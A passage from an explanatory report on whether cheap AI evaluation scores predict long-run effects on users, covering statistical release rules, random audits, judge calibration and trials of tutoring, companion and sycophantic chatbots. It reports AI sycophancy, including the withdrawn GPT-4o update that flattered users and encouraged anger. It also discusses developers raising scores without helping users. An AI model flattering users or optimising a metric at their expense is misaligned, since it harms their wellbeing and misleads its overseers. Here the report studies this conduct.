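A more precise test also reduces the required gain. With an R² of 0.6, halving the standard error of the score lowers the required gain from 2.94 to 2.36 points, while doubling the standard error instead raises it to 5.18.

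Most released changes score well above the threshold, so only about 5% of released changes fail to improve the outcome. That margin shrinks if developers keep adjusting a change until it just passes. The company must also estimate the line from its log. Schultzberg simulated this estimation with a stricter limit of 5%. One in five logs of 100 past changes produced a rule that exceeded the limit, as did about one in seventeen logs of 400.

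The middle option, an A/B test, takes much longer for long-run harm than for customer support. Each test would have to last a year, and at an R² of 0.6, four in five changes would need one. The rule also limits only the chance that a change moves the outcome in the wrong direction. A safety team would care how far harm might rise, and might not accept a 10% chance of a serious increase.

### A test on real headlines

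Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. The analysis excluded experiments with faulty randomisation or too few views and kept one headline change from each of the remaining 183. A language model rated how clearly each headline stated what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

True differences made up 93% of the variance in the score effects and 74% in the click effects, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. The corrected R² was 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so all 183 changes would have gone to an A/B test instead of being released.

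The rule should behave this way when a score has little to do with the outcome. This result is weak evidence about evaluations in general, because a headline that tells readers everything may give them less reason to click. But safety tests can have a similar mismatch if graders reward careful wording while harm depends on how much time people spend with the chatbot.

Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten groups by type of edit, such as adding or dropping a feature of the text. The highest R² in any group was 0.15, and no group showed a clear relationship, but with only 9 to 27 changes each, the groups were too small to rule one out.

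### Mixing unlike changes

Combining the groups gives a larger sample, but it can create a relationship between score changes and outcome changes that doesn't exist within any group. Suppose two kinds of change are equally common. Small edits to a chatbot's instructions lower both the score and the outcome by 3 units on average, and new models raise both by 3. Within each kind, the effects on the score and the outcome are independent, and each has a variance of 1.

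Across the whole record, the difference between the two kinds adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance. The pooled R² is therefore 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. But among new models the R² is zero, so a company choosing between two of them would learn nothing about their outcomes from their scores.

Schultzberg simulated a less extreme case, with an R² of 0.72 for one kind of change and 0.02 for the other. Pooling the two kinds gave an R² of 0.27. When applied to the kind with the lower R², a rule fitted to the pooled data released about 10% of changes, and 10.6% of those releases failed to improve the outcome, more than twice the intended 5%. A rule fitted to that kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an experiment.

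In Schultzberg's view, the extreme case of this mistake is to validate a benchmark on very different models and then apply it to small changes in one product.

The paper recommends defining the kinds of change before looking at the data, then testing whether all kinds have the same slope and whether the fitted line predicts changes left out of the fit. These checks work only if the changes are divided into the right kinds. In another simulation, a fifth of changes belonged to an unrecognised group with a weak link between score and outcome. The estimate of R² was nearly correct, but 26% of releases failed to improve the outcome, although the limit was 10%.

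### Why a working rule needs random audits

Once a company starts using the rule, it stops collecting some of the data that justified the rule. It runs experiments only on changes that score between 3.02 points worse and 2.94 points better, so it never learns what happened after the releases with the largest gains. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 100% among those releases.

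This matters most if developers learn to raise the score without helping users. In a simulation of this, true score gains above 2 points begin to make the outcome worse. The company considers 150 changes each period and releases about 19 without an experiment. The share of these that fail to improve the outcome rises to 31%, or about six per period. Monitoring the ongoing A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs, because nearly all the damage comes from changes that skip those tests.

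The remedy is to audit some of the releases, chosen at random, by running an experiment on them anyway. Random selection makes the audited releases representative of the rest. In the support example, the audited releases should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a smaller average improvement is a warning. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods. Harmful releases fell from 59 to 23 per run.

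Audits don't have to delay a release, because the company can give the new version to most users and keep a few randomly chosen users on the old one. But the simulated company needed roughly 27 audited releases to notice that something was wrong. An AI developer with a few major releases a year would take far longer to audit that many, and each audit of long-run harm would last a year.

### Calibrating cheap scores on a trusted sample

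Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, take a different approach that needs no long record of past releases. A cheap judge scores every reply, and a trusted but expensive source grades a small sample. The method has three steps:

1. Use the sample to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into predicted trusted grades. The curve can also take account of other features, such as the length of a reply, because judges often favour long ones.
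2. Apply the curve to all the replies from each model and average the predictions.
3. For each new model, obtain a few trusted grades and check whether they differ from the predictions on average.

The third step tests the residuals, which are the trusted grades minus the predictions. A model's true average equals its predicted average plus its average residual. If the average residual is zero, the predictions for that model are right on average, whether or not Prentice's criterion holds. If the average residual isn't zero, the company can refit the curve for that model or decline to report a figure.

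Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on five "policies" (combinations of model and instructions), using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With trusted grades for only 5% of the data, the method ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of full grading. Across all the settings they tried, it ordered an average of 94% of pairs correctly. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw scores missed the true value in all 50 runs, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

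The curve from the baseline policy overestimated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful policy, and the test detected this through an average residual of −0.31. The curve passed the test for a near-copy of the baseline, a more expensive model and a version with different instructions. The same test could reveal a judge that is less accurate for one model than for another.

The trusted grades in this experiment came from GPT-5, a stronger model than the judge. The results therefore show that a cheap AI grader can be corrected to agree with an expensive one about the same replies, but not that either grader predicts what happens to users. Landesberg and Narayan expect companies to use human ratings or business outcomes as the trusted grades, and the calculation would work equally well with harm measured after a year. But the residual test requires some trusted outcomes for every new model,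 so people would have to use model B for a year before the company could run the test.

The basic test also checks only the average error. If the curve overestimates harm for most users and underestimates it for a vulnerable minority, the errors can cancel. Testing the residuals separately at different levels of the predicted grade would detect some of these cases.

### How many releases are there to learn from?

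The effect on long-run harm is probably known for very few AI releases, though nobody appears to have published a count. Measuring it would require a group of users to stay on the old model while others moved to the new one. If a company switches everyone at once, any change in harm over the next year could have many other causes.

Even a determined company would build up such a record slowly. If it released a model every eight weeks and followed randomly assigned users of the old and new versions for a year after each release, it would have about 13 complete results after three years. If those results gave an R² of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.86 even with no measurement noise, so the score could be anything from nearly useless to excellent at predicting outcomes.

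Larger studies would not solve this. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2025) analysed six sets of COVID-19 vaccine trial data, with nearly 109,000 participants in total, to test whether a vaccine's effect on antibodies predicts its effect on infections. They then repeated the analysis on invented data, first with each trial four times as large and then with four copies of each trial.

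| Data | Correlation between effects | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six trials | 0.77 | 0.12 to 0.91 |
| Six trials, each four times as large | 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.87 |
| 24 trials | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.85 |

Adding more trials narrowed the interval a great deal, while enlarging each trial barely helped. Even the interval in the first row may be too narrow, since in simulations with six trials such intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Two of the six trials were clear outliers, and without them the relationship would have looked strong.

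The antibody measure in the table adjusts for the virus strains circulating during each trial. Without that adjustment, the correlation was only 0.47, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.79. AI releases have a similar problem because how people use chatbots changes between releases. To adjust for this, a company would need to know which changes in use matter for harm.

Old results can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.98 from ten trials, when patients had few other drugs available after their cancer progressed. A later analysis of 22 trials, when more treatments were available, found an R² of 0.46. A company that waited for a long record of AI releases would face the same risk, since its earliest entries would describe models and habits that no longer exist.

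An earlier safety screen can also make the correction for noise fail. Schultzberg gives an example in which the true R² is 0.6 but the log includes only changes with above-average scores. The correction then subtracts more variance than the narrowed data contain, and the estimate is 1. Someone who knows the old screening rule can correct for this.

A company could get more data points by splitting each release's data by country or user group, as Buyse and colleagues did with hospitals. This would show whether effects on score and harm are correlated across these groups. It would be less useful for predicting the effects of a new model, because every group in a release experiences the same change.

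With so few cases, a company has more reason to use past releases to reject a score than to approve one. Two or three careful studies showing that better scores came with more harm would be enough reason to stop relying on the score alone. Two or three favourable results would leave the trial-level R² almost unknown, and the company would have to rely on assumptions about how much the next release could differ from those it had studied.

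## Studies of AI use that measured both early and later effects

A long record of AI releases and their effects on users would take years to build, but some researchers have already compared early and later effects of AI on students, doctors and people who talk to chatbots about their lives.

In a surrogate paradox, the AI improves an early measure and better early results are associated with better later outcomes, yet the AI makes the later outcome worse. Several studies show the early improvement and the later harm, but not the association between the two measures. They show that the early measure was misleading, but not that anyone had evidence for trusting it.

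### Students who practised with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in autumn 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The experiment took four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. All the students then took the same exam without AI.

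| Compared with the textbook group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Practice scores correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but they wrongly ranked GPT Base above the textbook, whose users scored higher on the exam. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". This would be a direct effect, as defined earlier, because the software raised practice scores without the learning that practice usually brings. Among students who work unaided, those with higher practice scores very probably also get higher exam scores. If so, this is a surrogate paradox in the looser sense, but the headline results do not report that correlation.

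In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern within about 15 minutes. Their three experiments included 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, then lost access without warning. This group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who never had AI. The GPT-5 group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

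Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check with the AI's help. In the second experiment, all 667 participants took a short pretest without AI. The gap on the final problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipped problems could have been due to chance.

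The second experiment also asked people how they had used the AI.

| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
| None | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. Those who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group. Using AI can't explain that difference, so the groups probably differed in some other way, even though their pretest results were similar. The Turkish experiment is better evidence for hints because the researchers decided which group got which tool.

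Other studies of AI tutoring have found gains in learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to study algebra and statistics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints.

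Evidence from whole courses is less conclusive. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* describes four AI tutors for pharmacy courses at the University of Houston. Students liked them, and grades were higher than in earlier years. Early approval was therefore followed by better grades, but different students or easier exams could also explain the rise. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This is mildly reassuring about short studies, but it doesn't show how students do after losing access to the AI.

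### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel called adenomas, some of which can turn into cancer. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports on a Danish trial with 795 patients. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, was 59.1% with an AI system that highlights suspicious spots and 46.6% without it.

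According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a higher detection rate lowers the risk of death and of bowel cancer after the examination. AI improves this early measure, but evidence of its effect on cancer itself is missing. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that AI mostly helps doctors find very small polyps, and that no long-term studies show whether finding more of them prevents deaths. The old link between detection and survival may be weaker for these extra polyps, which would violate comparability.

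Doctors who use AI may also get worse at detecting adenomas without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI for other examinations and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

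A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in which patients had an examination without AI. If both results held in one hospital, AI would raise detection by 12.5 points when doctors used it and lower it by 6 points when they didn't. Overall detection would then rise if they used AI in more than about a third of examinations. Fading skills would reduce detection less in a hospital that always has the AI available than in one that uses it only occasionally.

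Some effects on skill may be hard to measure. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 professionals for a year at a hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. Early on, planning was 15% faster and the plans looked better. After a few months, participants began to say that they approved plans too quickly and that their intuition was "rusting". These reports came from interviews, workshops and sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. They don't show how much anyone's skills had declined, which is a reason to test skills directly.

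### Companionship over weeks and months

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of chatbot use up to that time. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

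People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those with text. A company that judged its product by time spent would prefer the voice. But across the whole trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. More time spent was therefore a warning sign, so this is not an example of the surrogate paradox, which requires an early measure that looks reassuring.

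The effect of the voices is harder to determine. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. But the voice also changed how long people used the chatbot, and this comparison leaves out that part of its effect. The advantages faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice.

The trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people fell slightly across all conditions, but Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

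Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's efforts to befriend people affect them. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal, by adjusting the model's internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones. The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100.

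| Measure | Difference for the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was in the first session | +11 points |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Interest in AI companionship in the future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | None detected |
| Social health after four weeks | None detected |

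A month later, people preferred the friendlier versions much less strongly than their first impressions had suggested. They also became more attached to these versions, with no measurable benefit to their health. The friendlier versions didn't measurably worsen average health either, so this comparison doesn't show the harm that the surrogate paradox requires.

A second comparison in the same trial comes closer. Kirk and colleagues also assigned people at random to discuss either emotional topics or politics. In the first session, those with emotional topics found the chatbot more likeable by 3.9 points. After four weeks, their emotional health was slightly worse than that of people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11). The first and third signs are both present, but we would still need to know whether people who liked the chatbot more at first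 usually had better emotional health later. The harm is also relative. People with emotional topics did no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so they may simply have missed a benefit of discussing politics. (The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two groups.)

Comparing two chatbots can also miss an effect they share. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions had personal details from earlier conversations or from a questionnaire, and one version had none. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly through repeated use, whichever version they had. If repeated use also caused harm, a trial that compared only these versions could show no difference between them.

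Few studies have lasted a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it intensively at first tended to still do so at the second survey, when heavier users reported lower wellbeing and less time with others in person. Early use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing, and the indirect link through continued use was very small.

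This study linked early measures to later ones, but it had no experimental groups, so it cannot show what the chatbots caused. Heavier use and lower wellbeing were also measured in the same survey, and people who were already doing badly may have turned to the chatbot more.

### Flattering advice

Sycophancy is a good test of whether user approval can stand in for longer-term benefit. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that sided with them less readily. People rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and trusted that chatbot more. They also became 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts,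 had similar results.

The researchers took these measurements right after the conversation and asked only what people intended to do. Someone who felt justified then might still apologise later.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans in four groups for three weeks. Three groups each discussed personal problems with one type of chatbot (sycophantic, neutral or challenging) in 12 sessions, and the fourth had no chatbot.

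After each session, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and they found the conversations more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people, and the two groups didn't differ in how well they felt other people understood them.

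This trial has the first and third signs, and some evidence about the link. In a statistical analysis of what might explain the lower satisfaction, the important factor was how close the chatbot came to making participants feel as understood as other people did. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic chatbot. Feeling understood by the AI did not, on its own, account for the lower satisfaction. These results are a reason to distrust high session ratings, but they don't show that high ratings normally go with a better social life, as the paradox would require.

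Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which people were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The difference might be smaller in ordinary use, where an AI has fewer occasions to be sycophantic.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o in which 2,302 British adults took part. Of those who discussed matters such as their health, 75% said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. The researchers asked about wellbeing right after the conversation and again two weeks later (Popular Science, *Stop asking AI for life advice*). Willingness to take the advice was a poor guide to its benefit, though the lack of improvement is not evidence of harm.

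### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release:

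| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy before release | None |

OpenAI followed its quantitative results despite the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The company had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In an announcement that a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

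We can't tell whether this was a surrogate paradox, because only the first sign, the effect on test results, is known. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of harm to users and no evidence that models with better test results had previously done people more good. The problem became obvious within days, so finding it didn't require following users for a year. A test for sycophancy could have caught it before the release.

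OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. These changes would help less with harm that builds up over months.

### Cases where early and later effects agreed

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people question painful beliefs about a breakup. People who had used it were less distressed than a control group after seven days, and still were a month after the session. Among the 173 people who answered at one month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group.

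The advantage was smaller after a month but in the same direction. A company that stopped measuring after a week would have correctly concluded that the chatbot helped, but overestimated how much. The direction may have stayed the same partly because both measurements used the same questionnaire, so the first was an early value of the outcome itself, as at Netflix and in the job-training programme.

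In some of the trials of longer use, early effects also lasted. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and this shift appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. Kirk and colleagues found that people saw the friendlier versions as less like a tool and more like a friend. That difference was present by the end of the first week and didn't change significantly afterwards. A one-week study would have led to the same conclusion about either measure.

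Choosing a different early measure can also remove the conflict between early and later results. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the friendlier versions as clearly more engaging but not more helpful. The difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points out of 100, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.3, and it stayed stable over the month. The friendlier versions did not improve people's health either, so the helpfulness ratings agreed with the later result while the engagement ratings did not. One trial isn't enough to show that helpfulness ratings are generally reliable, especially as people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful.

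Agreement after a few weeks may still not last. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Some had used AI for social and emotional conversations every day, while others had carried on as usual. Neither group had become measurably more dependent after five weeks, although the daily users felt more attached. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered questions about problematic use, such as difficulty controlling how much they used AI.

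Participants who reported stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment had more problematic use a year later. This held for every kind of motive, including practical ones. The link appeared to depend more on whether people were using AI to manage their feelings by then than on how often they used it. So a question about motives provided an early warning that the five-week measure of dependence did not. But the researchers measured problematic use only at the one-year follow-up, so some people may have had the problem all along.

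### How many of the three signs each study found

| Study | Effect on the early measure | Link between early and later measures | Effect on the later measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Better practice scores | Likely, but not established | Worse exam scores |
| Liu and colleagues | More problems solved with AI | Not established | Fewer solved without AI |
| Colonoscopy studies | More adenomas found | Higher detection goes with fewer cancers | Unknown for cancer |
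| Fang and colleagues, engaging voice | More time spent | More time goes with more loneliness | Partly known |
| Kirk and colleagues, emotional topics | More likeable at first | Not established | Slightly worse emotional health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Better session ratings | Partial evidence, unfavourable | Less satisfying social life |
| Cheng and colleagues | Better ratings | Not established | Unknown for behaviour |
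| Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI | No comparison | More use goes with slightly lower wellbeing | No comparison |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | Less distress after a week | Not established | Less distress after a month |
| GPT-4o update | Good test results | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these studies establishes a surrogate paradox. The school experiment probably comes closest, and its researchers could settle the question by checking whether students in the textbook group who did better during practice also did better on the exam. The colonoscopy research needs a much longer study comparing cancers among patients whose doctors use AI and patients whose doctors don't.

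### What these designs cannot show

Most of the trials lasted between one session and four weeks. A harm that takes a year to develop could be absent from all of them, and the effects they found could later fade or grow. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the loss of social satisfaction would continue beyond three weeks. The longer studies of chatbot users either lack random assignment or have too few people for precise estimates.

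The trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If none of the 981 people in Fang and colleagues' trial had suffered a severe crisis, the true rate over four weeks could still have been about 0.3%, or about 300,000 people among 100 million similar chatbot users.

Most outcomes are self-reported. Someone who likes a chatbot may underestimate their dependence on it, or say they followed its advice when they only meant to. Kirk and colleagues added a small test of behaviour by letting people take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot, and after a month of use, 44% did. Exam scores and detection rates don't rely on self-report, which is one reason the evidence on skills is easier to interpret.

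People who leave a study may differ from those who stay. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, about 16% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete every session, and the Character.AI study lost 63% of its participants. If a trial has no outcome data for 16% of its participants and 5% of the rest come to harm, the share harmed among everyone who started could be anywhere from 4.2% to 20.2%. Similar dropout rates in each group do not remove this uncertainty, because different kinds of people may leave each one.

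The models tested in these studies are usually out of date by the time the results are published. The school experiment used GPT-4. The MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o, as did Luettgau and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Applying any of these results to a current model requires the comparability assumption. That assumption may be more plausible for a broad pattern of model behavior, such as giving answers instead of hints, than for the exact size of an effect.

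### Proposals for longer evaluations

Several proposals from 2026 would make measuring long-run effects a normal part of evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to treat a language model as an intervention and use established questionnaires to measure its effects on people's loneliness, attachment, mental effort, confidence in their abilities, values and wellbeing. They also call for datasets that combine months of conversations with the questionnaire answers, and for training methods that use the results.

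Questionnaires are slow, so Mitchell and colleagues discuss using a model to estimate people's answers from what they write, which could reveal a change while it is still small. But an estimate of loneliness from someone's messages would itself be a surrogate, and the researchers warn that such estimates are only weak approximations unless properly validated.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers train models to satisfy people in the moment and neglect what happens to them later. They list immediate benefits and possible long-term costs in four areas:

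| Area | Immediate benefit | Possible later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Faster work and less mental effort | Weaker judgement, memory and skills |
| Relationships | Advice and companionship | Less patience with other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence and lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | A safe place to explore ideas | Less trust in one's own judgement |

A company could use this as a list of measurements to take in pairs, one during the conversation and one months later. It is less useful for deciding how much later harm to accept in return for an immediate benefit.

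Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer an optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. They would judge it by delayed results, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Users could choose whether the model simply carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them, and could always overrule it. Training such a mode would be difficult because, if someone regrets a decision after three months and a hundred conversations, it is hard to know which replies contributed. People who choose the mode may also differ from those who don't, so a fair test would need to offer it to a random selection of the people who want it.

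The most developed proposal, already in use, is the benchmark in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). It has 809 measures of how a model treats its users, such as whether it guides a student's reasoning or just completes the task. One language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model being tested, and another judges the result. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. The majority view of human experts matched the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

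ImpactBench covers many harms that standard safety tests ignore, and a test like this might have caught the GPT-4o update. But it is a short evaluation, and its agreement with experts concerns the model's behaviour, not its effects on people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers must eventually relate such behaviour to measured human outcomes. Doing that for the current results would require randomly assigning people to the ten models and following them for months.

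## Sensitivity checks: how wrong the assumptions must be to reverse a verdict

A company that has to decide this month whether to release model B can't wait a year to see how its users fare. It must assume something about how scores relate to harm, but it can calculate how wrong that assumption would have to be to reverse its decision. Statisticians call this calculation a sensitivity check, and they call the smallest error that would reverse the decision the tipping point.

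Researchers have long used sensitivity checks for hidden common causes. If only an implausibly strong common cause could explain away a link between a drug and an illness, they have more reason to trust the link. Hsiao and colleagues say this work inspired their check for surrogates. The checks below need different kinds of data, so a company may be able to run only some of them.

### Capping the harm that bypasses the score

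A surrogate index relies on the surrogacy assumption, under which A's and B's users with the same early measurements come to equal harm. Dropping it entirely usually leaves a range too wide to help. Athey and colleagues also derive the range for the case where the two groups' harm differs by at most c at any given measurements. The true effect then lies within

index estimate ± c × E[ p(s)(1 − p(s)) / (p(1 − p)) ]

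As before, p is the share of people in the experiment who use B, and p(s) is that share among people with early measurements s. The average that multiplies c is a weight between 0 and 1. The company can calculate this weight from the short experiment, so only c requires judgement.

Suppose the index predicts 2 points less harm under B, and the weight is 0.8. With c = 1, harm falls by between 1.2 and 2.8 points. The tipping point is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, so the predicted benefit could disappear if B's users suffer 2.5 points more harm than A's users with the same early measurements.

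Comparability works in the same way. If harm at given measurements differs by at most c between the old data and the new experiment, the true effect lies within

index estimate ± c × E[ |p(s) − p| / (p(1 − p)) ]

This weight is larger when B changes the early measurements more, because the forecast then depends more on the old link between those measurements and harm. The table compares two experiments in which half the people use each model.

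| | Weight for bypassing harm | Weight for a changed link |
|---|---|---|
| B's users are 72% of people with one early result and 28% of people with another, equally common result | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Running example: 10% of A's users and 5% of B's have a flag | 0.99 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, a predicted benefit of 2 points disappears if 2.5 points of harm bypass the measurements, or if the old link between the measurements and the long-run outcome has changed by 2.3 points. In the second, the predicted benefit disappears if 2 points of harm bypass the measurements, but the link would have to change by 20 points to have the same effect. A company worried about both failures can add the two margins of error together.

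In the job-training data from California, the index predicted after six quarters that the programme would raise employment by 6.1 percentage points. The weight for a changed link was 0.27, which is the width of the range without a cap when the outcome lies between 0 and 1. So the link would have had to differ by about 23 points between Riverside and the other places to cancel the predicted gain. The measured difference averaged 1.1 points, although it could have been larger for some kinds of people.

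The calculation is often simpler for a new AI model. If the company's long-run records come only from users of A, the weight for bypassing harm is 1, so the tipping point equals the predicted benefit.

These ranges leave out sampling error, so a careful evaluator would start from the end of the index's confidence interval closer to zero. They also concern only average harm, so a model could stay well within the cap on average while seriously harming a small group.

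### Letting the old link drift

A cap treats every failure within it as equally possible. Hsiao and colleagues instead give probabilities to different failures, in three steps:

1. From an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, estimate a curve for each treatment that shows the average outcome at each value of the surrogate.
2. Bend both curves at random, hundreds of times. The researcher chooses how large and how smooth the bends can be.
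3. Each time, apply the bent curves to the surrogate values in a new study, which has no outcome data, and calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome.

The "resilience probability" is the share of these calculations in which the treatment does harm. The name is misleading, because a high value means the surrogate paradox is likely. Hsiao and colleagues reverse its meaning in their closing discussion, where they call a surrogate with a low resilience probability "fragile". The resilience bound is the effect that 90% of the calculations exceed, so a positive bound is reassuring. The resilience set contains all the choices about the bends that keep the bound at or above zero.

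The researchers tried the method on two HIV trials that each compared three-drug treatment with two-drug treatment. For the 830 patients from the earlier trial, ACTG 320, they had both the surrogate (the change in the count of a type of immune cell over 24 weeks) and the outcome (the change in the amount of virus in the blood). For the 352 patients from ACTG 193A, they had only the immune-cell counts. They changed the shape of the curves in three ways.

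| Type of bend | Resilience probability | Resilience bound |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth random curves (Gaussian process) | 1.4% | 0.41 |
| Polynomials | 3.6% | 0.31 |
| Waves (Fourier series) | 14.4% | −0.18 |

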